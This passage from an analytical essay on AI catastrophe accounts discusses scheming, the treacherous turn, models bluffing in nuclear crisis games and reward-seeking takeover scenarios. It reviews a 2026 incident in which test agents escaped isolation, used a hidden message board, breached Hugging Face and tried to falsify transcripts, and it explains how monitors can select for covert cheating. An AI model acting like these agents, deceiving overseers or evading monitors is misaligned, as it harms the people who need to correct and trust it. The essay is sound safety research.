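The wins exclude games in which a model played itself. Claude and GPT-5.2 usually made fairly accurate forecasts, but some of their mistakes were disastrous. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every time. As a deadline approached, it became far more aggressive, which its opponents did not predict. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12. It noted that desperation might override GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but forecast only a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

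Claude identified the danger but gave it too little weight. An AI system could make the same mistake about a government that had tolerated a series of small provocations. Even an accurate record of the government's past responses would be a poor guide to what it would do once it had little left to lose.

The games also tested whether the models could act on their understanding of an opponent. Claude's signals matched its actions 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, which built trust. When it chose actions rated between 200 and 500, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Its opponents never adapted, although their records of earlier turns contained the pattern. GPT-5.2 attributed the mismatch to poor self-control and apparently did not consider that it might be deliberate.

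Payne's description of the models' deception as spontaneous seems too strong, because the models had to choose a signal and an action separately on every turn, which made it obvious that they could bluff. They also had to make a forecast before every move, so the games cannot show whether a model would have thought about its opponent without that requirement.

The opponents were also language models, and they behaved oddly by human standards. No model ever chose any of the eight available actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games. Real governments often make concessions, and none has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A model's success in predicting other models is therefore weak evidence that it could predict what a cabinet would do. That success would be more relevant if governments came to rely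 on similar models for advice.

The sample is small, and Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios. All three models are much less capable than the best ones available at the end of 2026.

Comparison with earlier experiments suggests that models have become better at telling opponents apart. According to Payne, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. In Payne's later games, each model formed a distinct and largely accurate picture of the others. We would expect models to improve in this way, but the experiments differ too much for a direct comparison.

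Payne also describes work on Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. By 2021, AI had reached superhuman performance in a version without negotiation. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues described a system that could negotiate impressively in words and also showed a worrying tendency to deceive. Playing well without negotiation required a good model of how opponents move, and negotiating also required some idea of what would persuade them.

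In a 2025 experiment, Payne and Alloui-Cros had AI models play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this was disastrous for them. Both companies' models reasoned about their opponents' strategies. Evidently, a model can reason about an opponent and still respond badly, or its preference for cooperation can outweigh what it understands about the opponent.

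### Using knowledge of people unprompted

A forecasting question names the institution that matters and asks what it will do, whereas an agent doing a job has to notice for itself that a bank or a ministry might affect its plan. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could probably have answered sensibly if asked how a company responds to intruders, but they rarely considered the people there.

Games are closer to the real problem because the model has to act. But the rules specify who the opponent is, which moves are possible and what counts as winning. In real life, an agent seeking more power would have to work out who might oppose it, and a trade union or foreign court it had never considered could ruin its plan. A model that plays a ruthless leader in a game may also just be following instructions and have no tendency to pursue power in its other work.

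This is only partly reassuring, because developers could easily prompt agents to use what they know. A company whose agent negotiates with suppliers has an ordinary commercial reason to tell it to predict people's reactions before every step. Its developers might also train it on negotiations until it made these predictions without being told to.

Researchers could test whether an agent uses its knowledge of people unprompted by giving it a long, ordinary job and changing one fact about people while keeping the technical facts the same. For example, an agent opening a warehouse in a simulated town might have to choose whether to apply for a permit now or in two months. In one version, the council faces an election next month and is likely to reject a noisy building until the election is over. In the other, the election has just taken place, and delay would only cost money. The agent comes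 across the election date in its files, but its instructions don't mention the council's motives.

The researchers would run each version under three conditions: asking the agent directly what the council would do, telling it to consider people's reactions before it plans, and simply giving it the job. Suppose the agent predicts the council correctly 90% of the time when asked, and picks the better date in 85% of runs when told to consider reactions but only 55% when simply given the job. Guessing would give 50%. This agent can predict the council and use its predictions to plan, but it rarely does so unprompted.

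A test of global awareness would need more institutions, and they would have to respond to one another as well as to the agent. A newspaper might report on the permit, which could lead a ministry to intervene and a bank to delay its loan. The researchers could then see whether the agent revised its plan after the first unexpected response. To test whether it would use the same knowledge to seek power, they would also need to give it something to gain by exceeding its instructions, such as lasting influence over the council, and vary whether anyone was likely to object.

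The agent might recognise the test and behave differently, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did in the blackmail experiments. And if language models play the council and the ministry, the agent may predict them well only because it makes the same mistakes they do about how officials behave. Researchers could instead recreate real disputes that ended after the agent's training and use the real council's decisions. But the record would contain the council's response only to the plan that people actually tried, and the agent might choose a different one.

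## Which accounts of AI catastrophe need global awareness

An agent that understands governments but rarely thinks about them unprompted would probably be bad at planning a takeover. That weakness makes it less dangerous only if the catastrophe requires such a plan. In some accounts of AI catastrophe, an AI system has to outwit governments. In others, people do the planning, or many systems together cause the disaster without any of them foreseeing it.

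### Takeovers that AI systems plan

The system in Bostrom's four-phase scenario needs the most awareness. Before it acts openly, it has to predict, without anyone else's help, how armies, banks and voters would respond. It doesn't need this understanding from the start, because organisation-level awareness may be enough while it hides inside one company and studies governments.

A coalition of AI systems could divide the necessary knowledge among its members. One might understand courts, another electricity markets, and another a particular country's army. Carlsmith notes that copies of a system may share information much more effectively than human groups do, and that even systems with fairly different objectives might cooperate against people. No member would need a model of the whole world, but the members would have to combine what they know. If the court specialist files a lawsuit that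 leads the government to guard its power stations, the electricity specialist would need to know.

Other systems could join late with much less understanding. Carlsmith describes a misaligned system that behaves well long after deployment because seizing power isn't worth the risk, then tries to seize it once other systems have badly disrupted civilisation. It has to notice that people can no longer stop it, but it doesn't need to know how to make that happen.

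These takeovers are clear cases of misaligned power-seeking, and human opposition is the main obstacle to them. Carlsmith also doubts his picture as a whole, because it feels to him like "a very specific way things could go" and he thinks such visions of the future are usually wrong. This doubt applies most strongly to accounts that need one long plan to work.

### Understanding training before governments

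*Scheming AIs* distinguishes scheming, which aims at later power, from gaming the training process just to get a high score. A model could become a schemer and then a threat as follows:

1. Training leaves the model with a goal that extends beyond the training episode.
2. The model comes to understand that developers are training it and what they reward.
3. It works out that performing well will protect its goal or give it more influence later.
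4. It behaves well until it has a good chance of escaping human control or taking power.

The second and third steps require the system to understand training and overseers, which is close to organisation-level awareness. Only the fourth step might require a model of governments, and the system could acquire that after deployment.

The third step does require some view of the future, because the model has to expect to gain more by waiting. Suppose it could achieve something worth 1 to it by pursuing its goal openly now. If it schemes instead, its goal has a 50% chance of surviving training, and if the goal survives, the model has a 10% chance of gaining power. Scheming is better only if that power is worth more than 20. If the model wrongly puts the second chance at 50%, scheming will seem better whenever power is worth more than 4. A mistaken view of the world can therefore make scheming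 more likely, and a model can start scheming without global strategic awareness.

Carlsmith estimated in 2023 that if standard training methods produced a goal-directed model that understood its training and was somewhat more capable than people, there was about a 25% chance it would be a schemer. His main reason is that a very wide range of goals would motivate scheming, whereas the other goals that lead to good performance are much more specific. This resembles the counting arguments that Thorstad criticises, and Carlsmith accepts that such an argument can neglect how strongly training selects between goals.

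Scheming may also fail to benefit a model. Training might keep changing the model's goal even while the model performs well, in which case scheming would not protect the goal. The extra reasoning that scheming requires could also lower the model's performance, and developers could strengthen this effect by giving models less time. Before a model understands its training, it has no reason to hide a faulty goal, so training penalises the goal whenever it leads to a lower reward. The later a model gains this understanding, the more opportunity training has to remove the goal.

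### Control of the score

An AI system might also try to take power to control its own rewards. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, on a wide variety of tasks, using human ratings and other measures of success. Alex learns to make creative plans and to understand its designers' psychology. Human raters make mistakes, so Alex sometimes earns a higher reward by deceiving them, and training reinforces the deception.

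The damage is limited while Alex remains in the laboratory. Magma then deploys many copies to speed up research, and people lose track of what the copies are doing. Eventually Alex can get the most reward by permanently taking control of its rewards from people, possibly by killing them. If people stop and penalise an early attempt, Alex may just become more patient.

An agent that falsifies its own performance score needs more awareness the longer it wants to keep that score. Suppose an agent runs a container port and can edit the database that records its performance. To keep a false score until this evening, it may need to understand only the database. To keep it for a year, it also has to mislead the port's managers and auditors. To keep it forever, it has to prevent anyone from ever switching it off, including courts and armies.

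OpenAI's July agents, whose tasks ended when they submitted an answer, were much closer to the first case. *Scheming AIs* points out that a model that seeks only reward within one episode might still attempt a takeover to get it, especially if the episode is long. Such an agent becomes more dangerous as developers train it on longer tasks.

Cotra argues that takeover is more likely than not under three assumptions: companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this kind of training keeps working as models grow, and companies take only basic precautions. Her reason for making the first and last assumptions was not that she believed them, and she called the exact story very unlikely. One could also object that training a model with rewards does not necessarily make it want rewards. Cotra replies that taking control would probably suit Alex's other possible motives too, but this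 reply relies on instrumental convergence and so faces the difficulties that Gallow and Tarsney identify.

### Coups in which people supply the strategy

People can also use AI to seize power for themselves. Tom Davidson and colleagues called this danger "AI-enabled coups" in 2025. A coup has usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. A leader with enough capable AI systems could replace them. The systems might openly obey that leader, or someone might have built a secret loyalty into them. A small group could also gain an advantage by keeping the most capable systems to itself.

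In such a coup, the plotters can supply the global awareness. A general may already know which ministers to arrest and which broadcasters to seize, so a drone guarding the parliament needs little more than its orders and a map. If the general is a poor strategist, an AI adviser could supply the strategy. The adviser would need to understand politics, but it could help without seeking power for itself.

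An AI-assisted coup usually isn't misaligned power-seeking, because the systems do what the plotters intend, and Carlsmith explicitly excludes scenarios in which AI empowers the wrong people. Secret loyalties are harder to classify, because if an engineer plants one without the company's knowledge, only one of the system's designers intended the resulting behaviour.

A coup in one country could also fall well short of a global catastrophe, since other governments might isolate the new regime or help its opponents. But it could make a later AI takeover easier. A leader who has replaced human officers with AI systems has few people left to check on those systems. If they turn out to be misaligned, they will already command an army without having had to work out how to get one.

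### Goals that are easy to measure

Some accounts involve no planner. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) begins with the difference between what people want and what they can measure. For example, reducing the number of reported crimes is easier than preventing crime, and persuading a voter is easier than helping that voter choose well. AI systems can try huge numbers of strategies, so they will become especially good at pursuing measurable goals.

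Suppose a police department uses AI to reduce complaints. By trial and error, the system discovers that complaints fall when the complaint form gets longer, and it doesn't need to know why. Staff may notice the problem and choose a better measure, but Christiano expects such corrections to become harder as the economy grows more complicated. People will then use AI to repair the measures too, and judge the repairs by something else that is easy to measure. Countries that slow down may fall behind economically and militarily. People gradually lose the ability to steer society, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

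Trial and error can partly replace strategic awareness. If a company's system tries a thousand messages to regulators and keeps using whichever wins the most exemptions, it can gain political influence with hardly any model of politics. This would be misaligned power-seeking if the designers wanted the system to serve customers and it learned to capture regulators instead. Making a complaint form longer would also do harm, but it would give the system little power.

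In a comment on Christiano's post, the AI researcher Carl Shulman doubted that this situation could last. He argued that if people still had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the manipulation, and that if they had lost the ability to do this, they would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano had written earlier in the same discussion that the period might look brief to an outside observer but could contain the last chance to prevent disaster.

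### Influence-seeking and sudden failure

Christiano also describes a more violent ending. Training might produce some systems that seek influence. They perform well because people give more responsibility to systems that do, and attempts to select for pleasant behaviour only teach them to appear pleasant. Society comes to depend on them. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes some automated systems to fail. Those failures put other systems in unfamiliar conditions, and they fail too.

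A system can fail in this way without understanding anything about power, but to benefit from the crisis, it has to recognise that people can't restore the old order and that it no longer gains from cooperating with them. Many systems could reach this conclusion separately because they all face the same crisis. Carlsmith cites Christiano's scenario as an example of how uncoordinated systems could jointly cause a catastrophe that none of them causes alone. The influence-seeking systems would be carrying out misaligned power-seeking even without a shared plan.

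Shulman thought Christiano's wording obscured that AI systems would end up controlling the armies. Christiano agreed that he had been unclear, but he expected people to lose control before AI armies could defeat a united humanity. Military leaders might issue an order and find that nothing obeys it. A faulty system can ignore an order without any strategy. But if the leaders then try to regain control, a system that can't predict their actions may soon lose its position.

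People might also be unable to take back work they had delegated. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano discussed a world with something like 100 billion AI workers. If we count the AI systems as people, almost everyone doing anything in that world would oppose taking the work back. The systems might successfully defend their position without having planned how to get it.

### Harms that accumulate

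*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a sudden, decisive catastrophe from an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. Hackers use household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories use AI to develop pathogens, and mass surveillance has changed how people behave. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. These harms can reinforce one another. For example, people who no longer trust official announcements may ignore instructions during an epidemic, and people without savings may be unable to stay at home.

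*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and multi-agent, with no single agent or defining event responsible. A propaganda system has to predict what its readers will believe, but it doesn't have to foresee the power grid failing. Most of the motives come from criminals, companies and governments, so most of the harms are not misaligned power-seeking. After a collapse, there may be no AI system in control.

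In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh considers only feedback that makes the damage worse. People also interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. Suppose a society has 100 units of resilience and collapses at 50. Each year AI destroys 6 units and repairs restore 4, so the society collapses after 25 years. But if people become alarmed when resilience falls to 80 and double their repairs to 8 units a year, the society starts to recover.

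Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries within an overall decline. The disagreement is mainly about whether people's efforts would grow faster than the damage. Jedlička also warns that the response could itself be disruptive. People could start a serious conflict because they expect advanced AI, even before it arrives, just as customers can ruin a healthy bank by expecting it to fail.

### Gradual disempowerment

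*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people can lose control without a sudden collapse. It starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part. In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. People can influence companies by choosing where to work and what to buy.

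If AI does most work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on human workers and close human oversight will lose business to companies that don't. Wages will fall as a share of the economy, and companies will have less reason to make what workers want. A government that gets its revenue from taxes on AI profits will have less reason to represent its citizens. Companies can also spend their profits on influencing politics and culture in favour of further automation.

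Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain wealthy but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. If the economy grows tenfold while the share going to wages falls from 60% to 6%, total wages stay the same, so workers may not feel poorer despite their smaller share. If bidding by AI companies then triples the prices of land and energy, the same wages buy only a third as much of either.

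An AI system needs only local awareness to contribute to gradual disempowerment. A purchasing agent may choose an automated supplier because it is cheaper, without knowing that millions of similar choices are reducing the influence of voters. Kulveit and colleagues stress that the process requires no "coordinated power-seeking". Aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to stop it, because the designers may intend these choices. Most of the process doesn't count as misaligned power-seeking, because owners deliberately give the systems more control.

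Jedlička makes the same objection here. People who are losing their jobs can strike, protest and vote for restrictions long before wages fall to 6% of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the pressures on each part of society spread to the others, as when companies use their wealth to weaken the laws that protect workers. This explains how resistance could fail, but it doesn't establish that it would. A strike has little effect once a company no longer needs the strikers, so people would have to resist while the economy still depended on them, when many of them might still be getting richer.

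### How the accounts compare

The table gives the least awareness that each account seems to require of the AI systems themselves.

| Account | What the AI systems must understand | Who or what supplies the rest | When global awareness is needed | Misaligned power-seeking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by one system | Governments, armies, economies and publics | Nobody | Before it acts openly | Yes |
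| Takeover by a coalition | A part each, and the whole between them | Other members | Before they act openly | Yes |
| Scheming | Training and overseers | Later learning | When the schemer tries to take large-scale power | Yes |
| Control of the score | The graders, then anyone who could reverse the score | Later learning | When outside authorities could intervene | Yes |
| AI-enabled coup | Their orders | Human plotters | From the start, but people can supply it | Usually not |
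| Easily measured goals | How to raise the measure | Trial and error | Possibly never | Sometimes |
| Influence-seeking and sudden failure | That good behaviour brings influence, and when it stops paying | Human dependence and an outside shock | Perhaps after the crisis, to keep power | Yes |
| Accumulative risk | Their own tasks and users | Human misuse and linked failures | Never | Mostly not |
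| Gradual disempowerment | Their own jobs | Markets, companies and governments | Never | Mostly not |

Global awareness matters most in accounts where an AI system has to defeat people who are trying to stop it. It matters much less where people help bring about the catastrophe, whether by plotting a coup or by choosing the cheapest supplier. Accounts in which AI systems need little awareness often depend heavily on this kind of help.

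### What each of Carlsmith's premises requires

**Possibility.** An agent arguably needs little more than local awareness to satisfy a weak version of the first premise. The software tester, for example, could predict the results of gaining computing power and of resisting shutdown. The AI agents of 2026 already satisfy this version or come close. This provides much less support for a stronger version that requires reasonably accurate predictions about governments and armies.

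The second premise, about incentives, is easiest to defend for agents with local or organisation-level awareness, because such agents are useful in software, purchasing and management. Fewer jobs require an agent to plan around whole governments. But companies tend to build general models and use them for many jobs, so they may produce systems capable of global awareness even when most customers don't need it.

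**Alignment difficulty.** Organisation-level awareness makes the biggest difference to the third premise. An agent that understands its overseers can behave well until testing ends, whereas one that ignores them may misbehave openly during testing, so developers can correct it or decide not to deploy it. Deceiving overseers doesn't require an understanding of wider political institutions. Local awareness could still be enough if deployment presents an opportunity that the tests didn't include.

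**Power-seeking.** Systems with only local awareness can satisfy the fourth premise, because its trillion-dollar threshold applies to the combined damage from all the systems. Ten thousand incidents that each cost $100 million would reach it. If the incidents were spread over ten years, there would be about 19 a week, and people would have plenty of time to respond. If copies of one model exploited the same software flaw in thousands of companies within a few days, they would have much less time. Carlsmith thinks the premise could fail, partly because the systems' abilities and time horizons might be limited. Agents with only local awareness are more likely to have these limits, but they could still damage the economy without understanding how it works.

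**Disempowerment.** The fifth premise requires the loss of control to be permanent, and local awareness seems least adequate here. Carlsmith expects serious failures to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to use less nuclear power. Agents that don't model these responses are poorly prepared for them.

The fifth premise could plausibly come true if AI systems have global awareness from the start or acquire it later. Many systems acting at once would not be enough without some further condition. If thousands of systems shut down banks and power stations on the same day, people could still repair them the next month. For the damage to be permanent, something has to keep people from recovering. Some of the systems might understand people well enough to do this, or people might depend on the systems so heavily that they can't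 remove them without losing food, electricity and medicine. In the second case, many agents that each defend only their own servers could together disempower humanity.

So the fifth premise doesn't strictly require any AI system to have global awareness, but without global awareness it requires people to have become extremely dependent on AI before they try to regain control. Shulman also suggests that some countries might lose control to AI while others keep it. A local takeover in the United States and China that left Japan under human control would be an enormous disaster, but it would not disempower nearly all of humanity.

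**Catastrophe.** The sixth premise depends mainly on what is lost and what AI systems do with the future, and much less on how well they understood governments when they took control. Carlsmith considers the premise very likely but accepts that a future run by AI could turn out well. A good outcome seems less likely if the systems in control pursue only goals such as keeping their servers running.

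Carlsmith's overall estimate leaves out most coups, much of the accumulative account and most of gradual disempowerment because they don't centre on misaligned power-seeking, so rejecting his fifth premise would not rule them out. He acknowledges that AI systems not covered by his first premise could seek power. He would raise his original estimate of 5% by perhaps a percentage point or two to cover power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all the premises.

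### Whether dangerous systems would already be aware

One could argue that these distinctions hardly matter in practice, because any AI system able to do this much damage would already understand the world. For example, a system that outperforms the best human political strategists must have a good model of politics. Carlsmith adds that an agent may need very similar awareness to see the benefits of power and to avoid getting caught. If so, the period in which agents seek power clumsily could be short, even if AI improves gradually in other respects.

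The July agents are a partial counterexample, since they broke into several organisations while rarely considering the people there, though their attack did far less than a trillion dollars of damage. The attack suggests that an AI system's hacking ability can be far more advanced than its ability to plan around people, although the gap might close quickly.

The reply is also stronger for some kinds of damage than for others. An AI system that intends to hold off several armies for years almost certainly has to understand them, so a planned takeover on that scale probably implies global awareness. A system that disables hospital computers may need only technical skill. A purchasing agent can contribute to gradual disempowerment by saving its employer money, even if it knows nothing about politics.

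## Clumsy power-seeking as an early warning

A system that can seize computers but can't predict how people will respond ought to be easy to catch. It will probably attract attention, provoke its opponents and lose most of what it gained, and people will then know what to look for in its successors. AI safety researchers call such an event a warning shot, meaning a visible, survivable failure that shows people a larger danger. If warning shots reliably come before any serious takeover attempt, the gap between local and global awareness protects people, because they will see systems with only local awareness fail first.

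A failed attempt is useful as a warning only if somebody notices it, works out what caused it, and changes something important before more capable systems arrive.

### Why the first attempt might come too soon

One version of the argument is nicknamed "Leeroy Jenkins", after a player in a World of Warcraft video who charges into battle while his team is still planning. If many AI systems aim to gain power, the first to act will tend to be the one that most overestimates its chances, and its failure will alert people to the others.

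Suppose 100 systems are secretly preparing, and each needs eight years to be ready. Their estimates of this time are correct on average but vary, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. The lowest of the 100 estimates is typically a little over four years, so the first attack comes about halfway through the preparation it needs. With only three systems, the lowest estimate averages 6.7 years, and a single system is as likely to wait too long as to act too soon.

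The calculation treats the estimates as independent, but 100 copies of one model might all make the same estimate. Fast progress could also help the attackers. If one system believes it needs four years, and three years later a newer one appears that needs only six months, the newer system acts first and may be right about its chances.

Some systems might seek power even though they know the odds are poor, like those Sotala describes that expect a rival to act first, and their failures would also be warnings.

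### The treacherous turn and the sordid stumble

Bostrom instead expects what he calls a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own goals once people can no longer stop it. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the website LessWrong, explains that a weak system has an incentive to appear friendly because its programmers then have less reason to shut it down or change its goals. Once it can resist them, it no longer needs to pretend. We would therefore see years of good behaviour from a treacherous system as well as from a safe one.

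The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because a web of lies quickly becomes complicated. This objection developed into the idea of a "sordid stumble", which Stuart Armstrong and a co-author contrasted with the treacherous turn. In a sordid stumble, a system with undesirable values reveals them before it becomes capable of deceiving people, because it lies badly at first and people catch it. Goertzel's point was slightly different, since he thought the system would probably acquire human values and have nothing to hide.

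Armstrong and a co-author doubt that a system must make a clumsy attempt first. They imagine a company that trains a system to choose news stories that readers will label unbiased. By trial and error, the system discovers that if it puts one blatantly slanted story among twenty others, some readers will call the twenty unbiased. It then finds versions of the trick that work on other kinds of reader. The system manipulates people from the beginning and steadily gets better at it, without ever telling a clumsy first lie.

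This system learns from an enormous number of trials, and it can fail with a million readers and carry on. A system learning how a government responds to the seizure of a data centre would get hardly any trials. The example therefore applies better to deception in everyday tasks than to takeover. A reply to the post suggests that developers could test for treachery in a simulated world whose inhabitants the system could manipulate. A treacherous system would then have to either manipulate them and get caught or hold back on purpose. But developers would struggle to distinguish a system that held back on purpose from one that had no inclination to manipulate anyone.

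An AI system could frighten people without being close to able to conquer a country. Human criminals regularly frighten millions of people without any prospect of ruling them, and the July agents caused widespread alarm without attempting a takeover. This weakens another argument against expecting warning shots, which is that few systems will be capable enough to frighten people but too weak to take over. People who make this argument also think a system in that range would probably realise it was too weak and wait.

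### Three abilities that may arrive in different orders

A debate about a post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger made the disagreement more precise. Hubinger expected advanced AI systems to be very similar. If the first ones were deceptive and developers missed it, the rest would probably be deceptive too. They could then all turn against people together, with no isolated failure for developers to learn from.

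A critic objected that this required a sudden jump in AI abilities, from hardly being able to deceive anyone to carrying out a coordinated takeover. The answer was that three separate abilities could all grow smoothly: taking over the world, deceiving people, and knowing whether one can currently take over. If a system becomes good at deceiving people and judging its own chances early, it will hide its aims and wait until it is likely to win, so the first attempt we see may succeed. Mutinous sailors similarly keep quiet until enough of the crew is on their side.

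The table shows what people would probably see if a system wanted to take over and the abilities matured in different orders.

| What the system can do before it is able to take over | What people would probably see |
|---|---|
| Neither deceive well nor judge its chances | Early, clumsy attempts |
| Judge its chances but not deceive well | No takeover attempt, but transparent lies about smaller matters |
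| Deceive well but not judge its chances | Good behaviour, then a premature attempt |
| Both | Good behaviour until an attempt that is likely to succeed |

The order depends heavily on how much a system understands about people. Organisation-level awareness may be enough to deceive the staff of one company, but judging whether a takeover would work requires global awareness. Developers' ordinary work gives a system far more practice at dealing with staff than with armies. It therefore seems plausible that for some time systems will be able to fool their overseers while misjudging the wider world. Their clumsy attempts to gain power would still serve as warnings, but they would come late and might be very destructive.

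A system that is waiting to take over might also deceive people for smaller gains, such as embezzling money or covering up a failed project. Many people who expect warning shots have this kind of case in mind and consider a failed takeover much less likely. Whether an embezzlement counts as a warning about takeover depends on how far people are willing to generalise from it.

### What people noticed before the attack

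The incidents of 2026 test whether people recognise clumsy power-seeking when they see it. OpenAI published the dates on which its staff saw signs of trouble. The incidents cannot test the treacherous turn, because nothing suggests that the agents were biding their time.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The warning did not lead to an effective response |
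| 27 June | A security tool detected agents probing the internal network, and responders traced this to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | The shared software server had crashed, and responders found evidence of an administrator-level break-in | They took the server offline, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |
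| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data were affected |
| 19–20 July | A security alert led OpenAI to stolen Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and told Hugging Face |

The agents were clumsy in the way the optimistic argument predicts, and people noticed them about eight weeks before OpenAI understood what was happening. The responders on 27 June correctly identified the test and the message board, but they apparently did not see why agents communicating through a back channel was more serious than an ordinary fault.

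According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the incident rebuilt the server on 5 July and erased the message board as a side effect. They did not know about the board or understand what the communication meant. They then restarted the tests with agents that had trained while an earlier board and unauthorised internet access were available, and by the next day these agents had a new board.

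Even the discovery that the two companies were investigating the same event depended partly on luck. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials after its own investigation, which had also found the address of OpenAI's server. If the agents of 19 July had drawn less attention, or the earlier ones had stored the credentials elsewhere, the companies might have taken much longer to make the connection.

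OpenAI published two accounts on the same day. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter account says they "should" have. "Should" seems right, because nobody needed a theory of AI takeover to be worried by agents that had broken through their isolation and were exchanging messages.

### What people did afterwards

Once OpenAI made the connection, it acted much faster. By 23 July it had reported shutting down every task using the model family behind the attack, though it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and alignment work. It wrote clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, who may stop a run and who must approve restarting it. These rules address the failures of May and June quite directly.

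According to 80,000 Hours, the wider response included an open letter on 28 July in which 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. In September he argued that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed.

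Officials responded mostly by seeking information. On 10 August, thirty House Democrats sent OpenAI a letter with 23 questions, and Representative Greg Casar, who led the group, later called the company's reply "insufficient". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena and that other states asked the company to preserve documents. On 10 September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and called it "reckless" that OpenAI had kept testing in an environment it knew was compromised.

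Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a regulator had set safety rules. In Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #179 Part 2*, Representative Ted Lieu cites the attack as an example of what the AI Kill Switch Act should address. More than 100 companies also signed a call for joint defence against AI-driven cyberattacks, but it contained no binding commitments. Better defences would help, but a company that was well protected against outside hackers could still train agents that try to escape.

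By mid-September, the largest changes had come from the embarrassed company, and the government response was mostly inquiries and proposals. Those could still lead to binding rules, but a warning has little effect if the urgency fades before the rules are made.

It is harder to tell how far the attack changed public opinion. A YouGov poll published on 14 September found that half of Americans were concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", but a single poll can't show how many of them would have said so in June, before the attack. Attention also depended on how much people knew about the agents, not only on how serious the events were. Platformer describes interest in the story as surging again at the end of August, six weeks after the attack, once METR and Redwood Research had published their investigation.

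*What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the hack was new, since AI models had escaped from tests before. The outside victim, the dramatic number of agents and the quotations from their reasoning probably all helped draw so much attention to it. An equally important incident could easily lack these features, for instance if the agents stayed inside their own company and left only a corrupted training dataset.

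Understanding the attack remained the weakest part of the response. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra lists five things she had got badly wrong before joining the investigation, including the number of agents and their reason for attacking. The team discovered the efforts to falsify transcripts, one of its most important findings, only on its second-to-last day at OpenAI, and might have missed them if the visit had been slightly shorter.

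METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that investigators would search training data to find out how often similar incidents had occurred. They might also retrain the model without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changed. Some natural responses to an incident make this work harder. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cotra criticises OpenAI's decision to lock the model away from researchers, who could have learned a great deal from it under better security. She also reports pressure to stop testing models for hacking skills, which would leave the skills in place but unmeasured.

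### Removing only what people can see

Developers who catch a model misbehaving will usually try to train the behaviour away, which can make the next model look better without making it safer. Armstrong and a co-author warn in a footnote that it would be disastrous to keep restarting and adjusting a system until it stopped setting off alarms.

Suppose an agent cheats openly in 100 training runs and covertly in 20. A monitor catches 90% of the open cheating and 10% of the covert cheating, and the developer deletes every run it catches. That leaves 10 open and 18 covert cases. The covert share of the cheating has risen from 17% to 64%, even though the developer seems to have made good progress by cutting total cheating in the data by more than three-quarters. If the remaining covert runs earned high rewards, training will now teach the agent mainly the kind of cheating that the monitor misses.

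Cotra makes this point about deleting runs, and recommends removing the tasks that reward cheating. Developers might also have to return to a version of the model from before the cheating began and retrain it on repaired tasks. She wants companies to keep monitors separate from the methods that calculate rewards, so that a model gains nothing in training from fooling a monitor.

This separation reduces the danger but can't eliminate it. Patel points out that OpenAI in effect penalised the July model for its candid reasoning, because investigators used that reasoning to discover what the model had done, and OpenAI then withdrew it. If developers keep discarding models that visibly misbehave and trying new training methods, they may eventually choose a method whose problems they can't see. Cotra agrees that this pressure exists but considers it much weaker than direct training, which can adjust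 a model's behaviour far more precisely.

OpenAI's plan includes rewarding models that recognise a broken task and stop safely or ask for clarification. This addresses a cause of the attack, since many of the agents had impossible tasks and had learned never to give up. The plan would be less reassuring if the models learned to stop only on the kinds of broken task that OpenAI's graders recognise.

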